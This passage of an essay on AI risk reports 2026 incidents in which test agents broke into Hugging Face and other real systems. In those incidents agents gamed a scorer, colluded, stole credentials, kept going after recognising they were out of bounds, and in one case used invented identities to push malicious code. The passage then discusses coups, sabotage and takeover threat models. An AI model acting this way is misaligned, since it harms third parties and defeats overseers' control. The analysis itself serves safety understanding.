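The trial can't rule out that AI helps. In two groups of about 76 people, those percentages correspond to four and five successes. Even if ten people in the AI group had succeeded, chance could easily have explained the difference. The models also dated from mid-2025, and newer ones are much more capable. A trial of ordinary novices also tells us little about the rare person who is unusually able, has years to work and wants to kill. It does show that a bad intention is not enough for this kind of harm, and that mid-2025 chatbots did not clearly make up for what the novices lacked.

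### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, though nobody had told them to. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August, on the same day that METR published its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR's three investigators, including Ajeya Cotra, had spent six days at OpenAI.

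The test, called ExploitGym, measures how well a model can hack. Each agent had to attack a practice program through one specified weakness and bring back a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. People had told the agents to hack, but only practice targets inside an isolated system.

The test's designers had unintentionally included some impossible tasks. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Agents given these tasks looked for another way to get a passing score, and discovered that they could leave messages for one another on a server meant only to supply them with software. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Of the tasks they discussed, 93 per cent were among the 198.

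Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without doing the tasks. They could have submitted these flags and passed. But they had read a paper about the test and believed that an automated scorer would check how they got each flag. Most of what they did next was an attempt to fool that scorer, though METR understands that OpenAI ran no such check.

The agents hoped Hugging Face would have clues about the scorer, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR looked at 100 that joined during the busiest hour. Ninety-seven showed an interest in how the scorer worked, and 89 in solutions or in records of other attempts. In both OpenAI's and METR's accounts, the agents were after a passing score. OpenAI says they wanted to find the answers, while METR thinks that understanding the scorer mattered more, because many agents were already sure that their tasks had no answer.

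The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's live dataset servers and copied four private collections of code. They also took passwords and some internal data. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" (Fortune, 2026). One agent avoided a step that could have deleted or restarted the company's servers, citing the ethical risk, but it kept using stolen credentials.

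METR found that agents often recognised that they were out of bounds. One wrote that the attack was outside the intended scope, but that its task was impossible and its peers were taking part. It concluded, "We should continue." At least one agent called the attack malicious and did not take part. In about 1,300 records, METR found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, and none that tried.

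### Two more sets of tests

OpenAI's first announcement of the incident led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) covers 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations.

Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the firm that provided the tests, this was false. Three different models were involved, and they reacted differently to signs that their targets were real:

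- Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. It took passwords and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four of its runs it eventually recognised that the system was real, and in none did it stop for that reason.
- Mythos 5 put a malicious software package on a public registry, where it was available for about an hour. Fifteen real systems ran it. Early on, the model had written that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, but it then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026.
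- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. When it concluded that the target was real, it stopped.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar problem in late July, though unlike the two companies, it had deliberately given its agents internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of seven models on hacking challenges. It records 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, spread across ten runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35.

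In the most serious case, an AI agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities, and used them to press one maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. No one had told it to deceive anyone or forbidden it to do so.

AISI is unsure when, or whether, the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that the institute declined the magazine's interview requests.

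### Neither hostility nor misuse

The table sets the cases side by side.

| Case | Human intention | System's apparent aim | Harm done | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | To spy on about 30 organisations | To carry out what looked like a security test | Break-ins at a few of the targets | Anthropic detected the campaign and closed the accounts |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | To measure hacking ability on practice targets | To get a passing score, often on an impossible task | Theft of passwords, some internal data and four private collections of code | Many agents stopped running for unknown reasons, and Hugging Face locked out the rest |
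| Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.7 | To measure hacking ability on practice targets | To find the flag | Theft of passwords and access to several hundred rows of data | No known intervention |
| Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5 | The same | To find the flag in a supposed simulation | Malicious code on 15 systems and theft of a security company's passwords | The registry's own security system removed the package |
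| Anthropic's tests, research model | The same | To find the flag | A break-in at one company | The model stopped by itself |
| AISI's tests, July 2026 | To measure hacking ability, with internet access | To solve the challenge | None found | A maintainer refused the code, and AISI ended the runs |

The espionage campaign is the only case of misuse, because it is the only one in which someone meant to harm the victims. In the tests, people wanted the agents to hack, but not to hack Hugging Face or a stranger's database.

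The people involved could still be at fault. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists signs that the company missed or did not act on. On 27 June, staff traced unusual network activity to the same kind of test and decided they did not need to stop it. On 5 July, they found that someone or something had taken full control of the software server. They took it offline, replaced it, and let the tests resume on 7 July. This was carelessness, which calls for different remedies from malice, because closing a spy's account does not fix a company's own badly designed test.

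Hostility doesn't explain the agents' behavior in the tests either. METR found that the agents often wrote about getting past automated checks, but very rarely about hiding from people. Its examples show no wish to hurt Hugging Face, which happened to have something that looked useful. This is much closer to the older prediction that machines would do harm through indifference while pursuing some other goal.

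The match isn't exact, though. During the attack on Hugging Face, one agent asked the others whether to email a researcher for access to his data. Another vetoed this because it would mean manipulating a real person, and the first obeyed. A completely indifferent system would not have cared about manipulating someone. Some agents also risked failing their own tasks to get information for the rest, which is odd behaviour for a system that pursues only its own reward. The models seem to have learned some limits, but these rarely held when a task was unfinished.

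This account relies on what the agents wrote while they worked, and on METR's interpretation of it. The records were so long that the investigators had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, to read most of them. The investigators did not notice it lying but could not rule that out, and they did not have time to check the counts of motives in detail. The agents' actions broadly support the account. They kept searching for the scorer's code and for records of other test runs, and showed little interest in anything else that Hugging Face had.

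### Bad tests or bad habits

Anthropic's explanation is more reassuring. It thinks its own incidents were "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", where the harness is the software and set-up around a model. Its models had good reason to think they were in a simulation, because Anthropic had told them they were.

People made mistakes in the other cases too. OpenAI gave its agents impossible tasks and a server they could share, and its staff let a test continue after the alarm on 27 June. AISI left internet access open and set no rules about real people. When OpenAI repeated the test with the instructions and software that its customers get, it found that the tendency to attack other systems could fall more than 100-fold. If instructions and ordinary safeguards make that much difference, leaving them out was a large part of the cause.

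Such mistakes explain how the agents reached real systems. They explain less well why many agents at Hugging Face, and Opus 4.7 in all four of its runs, carried on after recognising that they had gone too far. Impossible tasks do not explain every case either, because AISI says that in some runs an agent went out of bounds even though it had the instructions it needed to solve the challenge properly.

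The other explanation is that training had taught the models to finish tasks regardless of limits. The best evidence comes from OpenAI, which had little to gain by publishing it. During training, one agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the page had no way to set one. The agent took control of the computer it was running on to change the time, and the training program rewarded it for succeeding. OpenAI found that this kind of behaviour became more common over one of the training runs behind the main model in the attack. The more serious kinds of unauthorised communication between agents also rose sharply.

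OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the models' actions were misaligned with the goals of their tasks. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company concluded alignment had failed as much as security. It also reports that the behaviour first appeared more than two months before the break-in.

The evidence supports both explanations, which are compatible. Without the mistakes, the agents would probably have cheated inside a closed system and harmed nobody. If training had made them respect limits, the same mistakes would have done little damage. In every test, the agents were pursuing a goal that people had set, but they ignored the limits on how to reach it, which is still misalignment. Their behavior is not evidence that the models had ambitions of their own, and Anthropic saw no sign of that in its runs.

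### What to expect from better models

If bad tests were the main cause, incidents should become rarer as companies fix their tests, even while models improve. Better models should also be better at recognising a real target and stopping. Anthropic's newest model was the only one of its three that did so. But the company warns that three incidents are not an experiment. Mythos 5, which is newer than Opus 4.7, also behaved worse in AISI's tests than the other six models.

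If training is the main cause, more capable models should find more ways past their limits and keep trying for longer. OpenAI found that agents allowed to reason more were more likely to join the message board. The problem should also appear in ordinary work, where people often set impossible tasks without knowing it. An agent completing a company's accounts might find that a file is missing and look for a colleague's password. More capable models should also be better at hiding what they have done. In about 7 per cent of the records METR examined, agents had already faked some of what the record showed, although only in small trials.

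Researchers could decide between the explanations by giving a new model solvable tasks with clearly stated limits, in a sealed simulation that leaves a tempting way around those limits. If bad tests are to blame, the model should stay within the limits.

The nearest thing to a result so far is OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.1 Astra. In September 2026, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the model's planned October release because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. By then the company had spent two months tightening its security and its alignment training. If bad tests had been the whole problem, the new model should have done better. But outsiders don't know how well OpenAI designed these tests, or whether GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than earlier models. The decision also counts against the gloomiest expectations, since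 OpenAI found the fault before release and gave up a valuable launch because of it.

### Why a count of incidents is misleading

A catalogue of reports on hacking groups lists 37 labelled groups under Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse. OpenAI's, Anthropic's and AISI's agents went out of bounds in five cases in total. Counts like these can't show whether deliberate misuse is more dangerous than agents going out of bounds.

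The total number of incidents depends on what counts as one. The attack on Hugging Face could be one incident, or 700 if each agent counts separately. AISI describes one incident, ten runs and 19 actions. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a public monitor of AI incidents. Its entry *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) treats break-ins at three organisations as a single event. An AI-written note there attributes the event to a malfunction caused by misconfigured tests. Anyone who sorted the monitor's entries by cause would unknowingly accept one side of the argument about bad tests and training.

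Anthropic found break-ins in about one run in 23,500, and AISI found unsanctioned actions in one run in 12. Neither figure is the rate for AI agents in general, because the two organisations used different tests, gave different instructions and counted different things. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautions in *What Anthropic’s July 30 evaluation review adds for organizations deploying AI agents* that two disclosures in nine days do not establish an industry-wide pattern.

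The worst harms are also the least likely to appear in any count. Suppose that one danger kills 100 people every year, and another has a one in 1,000 chance each year of killing ten million. The second kills 10,000 people a year on average, which makes it 100 times worse. But there is a 99 per cent chance that it will not happen in ten years, in which case there will be 1,000 recorded deaths from the first danger and none from the second. This applies both to misuse, such as an engineered pandemic, and to a loss of control over AI, which could happen without anyone intending harm.

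Finally, the records depend on who investigates and what they disclose. An AI company can see misuse of its own service, but not what a criminal does with a model downloaded to his own computer. It can search the records of its own tests, but it also decides what to publish. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI limited METR's outside investigation to a few days in July. The investigation did not cover the earlier incidents in training or the later break-in at OpenAI itself. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's report, although METR says that nothing important to its conclusions was removed except where the report says so. METR admits that, while editing, it was aware that such a report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators.

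METR had called for broader investigations in late July, just before it began this one. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wanted outsiders to trace such behaviour to the training that produced it and to check whether the company's remedy would work. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* suggested that the law should require companies to submit to investigation after a serious enough incident.

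For now, whether anyone discovers such break-ins depends heavily on a company's willingness to search for them. The earliest break-in by Anthropic's models happened in April, and the company found it in July only because OpenAI's announcement had prompted it to look. Without that search, the public record would show no break-ins by Anthropic's models. The two victims the company managed to reach had noticed nothing.

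## How human conflict and self-improving AI affect each other

Careless people and badly trained models together caused the break-ins of July 2026, so it is hard to say which caused more of the harm. The same difficulty arises with human conflict and self-improving AI. Suppose there is an even chance that two states race to build self-improving AI, and that the chance they lose control of it is 20 per cent if they race and 2 per cent if they don't. The overall risk is then 11 per cent. Ending the rivalry would remove 9 of those points, and a reliable method of control would remove all 11. Because each remedy seems to remove most of the risk, nobody can sensibly divide it into a human share and a machine share.

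The numbers are invented. There are good arguments that the two dangers affect each other and so shouldn't be ranked separately. Rivalry can speed up automation, and automation can make rulers and institutions less dependent on people.

### Rivals who can't afford to wait

In a 1966 passage quoted by lukeprog, a writer named Cade argued that rivalry would force governments to hand their decisions to machines. Building a superhuman thinking machine would take a major national effort, he reasoned, so any nation that built one would use it for its most important decisions. Withholding information would make the machine's advice worse, but withholding nothing would virtually surrender control to it. Yet a nation led by such a machine would soon dominate the rest, so each major power would have to accept "mechanical ministers" or foreign rule. Cade expected this to end in a single dictatorship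 over the whole Earth. D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus*, from the same year, has a similar plot, in which the United States and the Soviet Union race to build superintelligent computers and one computer improves itself enough to take over the planet.

Cade's dilemma is too simple, because a machine that knows everything still doesn't have control if a minister can reject its advice. Nor would better advice necessarily lead to world domination, since a country without a navy can't impose a naval blockade, however good its strategist is. A weaker version of the argument is more convincing. Ministers who find that the machine is usually right will overrule it less often, and in a war they may not have time to overrule it. In VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think-tank, similarly warns about commanders who come to rely on machine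 recommendations under pressure.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang apply the same reasoning to self-improvement. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then head of Scale AI, which supplied training data. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does AI research, each working 100 times as fast as a person. Even if overall progress became only ten times as fast, a state might stay ahead of its rivals for years. They also think a state that did this at full speed would probably lose control of the AI, even with the best existing safeguards.

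They fear that governments would do it anyway. Just as some people said "Better dead than Red" during the Cold War, officials in an AI race might accept a double-digit chance of losing control rather than fall behind. By contrast, they report that when scientists feared the first atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk at three in a million.

Having a rival can make a government accept a much higher risk of losing control of AI. Suppose a government thinks that defeat by its rival would be 80 per cent as bad as losing control, and that it has an even chance of defeat if it holds back. The expected harm of holding back is then 40 per cent of the harm of losing control, so the government will prefer to race as long as the risk of losing control is below 40 per cent. If a treaty reduced the chance of defeat to 1 per cent, the same government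 would refuse any risk above 0.8 per cent. Diplomacy could therefore make AI safer even if safeguards stayed the same. This calculation leaves out the chance that the rival loses control, which a government can't prevent by holding back on its own.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and his co-authors don't think a voluntary halt would work, because armies want the abilities that would trigger it and each side would suspect the other of working in secret. They rely on deterrence instead. If one state tried to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would disable the project. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

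The rivals would start with spying. They could then secretly tamper with the training so that the finished model performed poorly, and after that openly launch cyberattacks on the data centre's cooling or power supply. As a last resort they could bomb it. Hendrycks and colleagues think states are already in this position, because data centres are so hard to defend. Putting one deep underground could take three to five times as long as ordinary construction, and hackers or disloyal staff could still get at it. A rival also has reason to attack whether or not it expects the project to succeed, because success may leave it at the owner's mercy, and an AI that gets out of control endangers everyone.

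To keep sabotage from leading to war, they want states to say in advance how they would respond to each step, and to build data centres far from cities. They also suggest that AI inspectors could examine a site's code and report only whether it was building a dangerous new model, without revealing secrets.

The main objection is that deterrence of this kind could cause a war. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts that deterrence could slow every side down but warns that it risks military escalation. If AI projects became very hard to hack or otherwise sabotage, states could deter each other only by threatening missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable. The paper also doubts that deterrence could stop progress permanently. Hendrycks and his co-authors don't claim it could, since they don't expect the standoff to last for decades.

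Projects that resist sabotage are an awkward problem for them because they also want companies to protect their models from terrorists, and the same security will make sabotage harder for foreign states. It is also unclear when a state should act. An intelligence explosion driven by software could happen in a data centre with no change visible from outside. A government that waited for proof might act too late, but acting on suspicion might mean attacking a harmless project. Inspections would help, but a state that feared sabotage might not want to show its rivals what to attack.

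### Rulers who need fewer people

Self-improving AI could also upset the balance of power within a country. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that seizing and holding power has always required many people to cooperate, including soldiers who obey orders and officials who turn up for work. If AI could do their jobs, they could no longer prevent someone from taking or keeping power by refusing to cooperate.

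Suppose a plot needs 1,000 people, and each has a 99 per cent chance of going along with it. The chance that nobody refuses is about 1 in 23,000. If machines do most of the work and the plot needs only 20 people, that chance rises to about 82 per cent.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe several ways people could use AI to seize power. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal to him personally. Someone inside an AI company could give a model a secret loyalty, which it might pass on to the models it helps to build. A small group might also have sole use of the most capable systems, and use them for hacking, planning or designing weapons. Self-improvement would add to these dangers, because people would have less time to examine each new model for a hidden loyalty, and a group a few months ahead could have much better systems than everyone else.

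The need for human cooperation is a weaker check than the calculation suggests, because people don't decide independently. A soldier is more likely to fire on a crowd if he expects the others to, and the worst regimes of the twentieth century found many people willing to help. Rulers also still need soldiers, and armies and ministries change slowly, as Kapoor and Narayanan would expect. But a conspirator inside an AI company would not have to wait for those institutions to change.

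Davidson and his co-authors recommend that developers train AI to refuse to help with a coup, as a good officer would. They also recommend audits for secret loyalties and wider access to the strongest systems. But the heads of the company or government that runs a system are the people best placed to remove its training against coups.

A plotter who replaced his human helpers with machines would have to trust the machines. If they were misaligned, he would have few people left to help him stop them from taking power for themselves. An attempted coup by people could therefore make a takeover by AI easier, so the two are not alternatives. Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*, reports that Chan and colleagues list loss of human control and weaker checks on power as separate risks of an intelligence explosion, but a coup of this kind could involve both.

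### Losing influence without a villain

People could also lose power even if no person or machine tries to take it. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that institutions serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because institutions can't function without people. The second reason is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen an economy or a state that didn't need people.

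People can buy what they want mainly because they earn money by working. Wages have made up about 60 per cent of American output for over a century. If AI does the work, money will no longer flow mainly to workers, and companies will have less reason to make what workers want. People might stay rich but gradually lose influence over what the economy produces or, in a harsher version, AI systems might outbid them for land and energy. Wages might also rise for a while before collapsing, so the early years could look like a success.

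States need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by AI profits to one funded by oil. Such a state depends less on its citizens, so it has less reason to listen to them.

Culture has also depended on people, because an ideology that destroyed its followers would eventually have nobody left to spread it. If AI systems could pass ideas to one another, a harmful ideology could keep spreading after the people it harmed were gone.

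Using a healthy institution to correct a failing one can create another problem. If a government taxed AI profits and paid everyone an income, much as the Ad Hoc Committee wanted in 1964, citizens would depend on the state for their money just as the state stopped depending on them for its taxes. Rivalry also makes it harder for a country to opt out. One that kept people in charge and gave up some of the profits of AI might fall behind one that didn't, and the most powerful economies could end up in the countries whose people had the least say. Butler's mill owner faced the same pressure from competitors when he had to buy a faster loom.

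*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios and points out that they all assume AI will keep progressing without interruption while people gradually lose their influence. This assumption needs a defence. If millions of people lost their wages, companies would lose customers and might have less to spend on data centres. Most of those people could still vote, and probably would. Kulveit and his co-authors expect companies to use their growing wealth to influence voters and governments. This is plausible, but tobacco companies did the same for decades and eventually lost many of their battles.

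The comparison with oil states is not decisive either. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it remained one as it grew rich, which suggests that good institutions can survive when a state needs its taxpayers less. But people still run Norway's ministries and serve in its army, so its example doesn't show whether democracy would survive if AI did those jobs.

Owning shares in AI companies might not be enough for people to keep their influence. Kulveit and colleagues cite a comparison with England's landed aristocracy, who owned a great deal at the start of the industrial revolution and still lost power to entrepreneurs. They admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent this kind of loss. Even if every AI system did what its designers intended, people as a whole could still lose control.

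### Where the remedies conflict

People who fear runaway AI want limits on self-improvement. Olson (2026) reports in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* that Chan and colleagues want ways to pause or slow automated research. Those who fear misuse want better defences. Hendrycks and his co-authors propose that governments track every advanced AI chip and that chips disable themselves if smuggled across a border. Kulveit and his co-authors suggest taxes on AI revenue, human oversight of important decisions and faster, more representative democracy, but they see limits on AI's influence mostly as stopgaps.

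The table shows how some of these measures would affect each danger.

| Measure | Runaway self-improvement | Misuse by small groups | Tyranny |
|---|---|---|---|
| One official AI project | Easier to slow down, because it has no rival | Fewer copies to steal | Worse, because nobody else could resist its owner |
| Free release of the strongest models | Harder to slow down | Worse | Better, because no ruler has sole use of them |
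| Better protection against theft | Harder for a model to copy itself out | Better | Little change, because insiders keep their access |
| Independent audits | Better | Better | Better, if the ruler doesn't choose the auditors |
| A treaty with inspections | Less reason to hurry | Little change | Little change within each country |

The worst conflict is over central control. Good wanted a single machine under the United Nations, which would remove the danger of a race. But if one project had the only powerful AI, whoever controlled it would be more powerful than anyone else. An American commission has proposed a national version, a "Manhattan Project" to build superintelligence first. Hendrycks and his co-authors reject this because they think it would provoke a war. China could see the site by satellite, they argue, and would have a strong reason to attack it before it was finished.

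Giving everyone the strongest models would make a monopoly less likely, but it would also give those models to terrorists, and a ruler who owned most of the chips could still run far more copies than his opponents. A more promising compromise is to let courts, opposition parties and rival agencies use the strongest models but not alter them, so that they couldn't remove the safeguards. However, whoever ran the models could still cut off an opposition party before an election.

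The different camps should find it easiest to agree on audits. Checking an AI for a secret loyalty to the head of a company requires many of the same methods as checking it for a goal that nobody intended. Both checks also require access that the company might prefer not to give.

### Promises and deadlines in 2026

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower AI development in a September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate their pace, and that countries cooperate. Anthropic promised to let in evaluators whether or not its rivals did, and OpenAI said it would match the promise. Coordinating the pace would require companies to agree with each other.

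President Trump rejected a slowdown, and later that month he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". On 29 September he and six AI companies signed an accord. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the accord is not specifically about machines that surpass people. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as an instruction to press ahead, sound optimistic and "police yourselves". The White House was considering whether to make the accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

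CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that, after meeting with officials on 3 December, the companies committed to setting up an internal team and hiring an outside auditor by the end of the year. They will also announce how they plan to keep models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, as happened at Hugging Face. They have until 31 January 2027 to adopt minimum standards for these controls, and aim to have an independent committee of each company's board review compliance by then. Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026) adds that the controls will cover cyber and biological security, and that the companies will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group.

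These commitments deal with misuse and misalignment, but none of the announced milestones limits how fast a company may automate its research. The commitments also do little about the concentration of power. A board committee might restrain a chief executive, but the company hires the auditor, and nobody outside the company can yet force it to act on the auditor's findings.

The United States and China also agreed in September to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Before Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent listed the dialogue's aims in Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. They were to avoid misunderstandings, share good ways to test advanced models, keep human judgment in control and have each country warn the other directly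 of serious incidents. Such warnings could keep one side from mistaking the other's accident for an attack. But they would not give either side a reason to slow down, because neither has promised to limit what it builds.

Bessent later said that Trump and Xi had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. This is the most direct answer so far to Cade's fear of mechanical ministers, but VOA reports that no written statement included the agreement. The agreement would also be hard to enforce, because an inspector could confirm that an officer had approved a strike but not that he had taken time to think about it. Liao says that China's army has tried to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries can, so an officer who stops to think gives up some of that advantage.

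On 22 November Alexandr Wang, by then Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, and that AI researchers would have to leave the "default path". Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, shared his essay and called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. Trump has said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. A congressional pause would bind American companies but not Chinese ones. In 2025 Wang and his co-authors had argued that even a treaty would fail if neither side could check what the other was doing.
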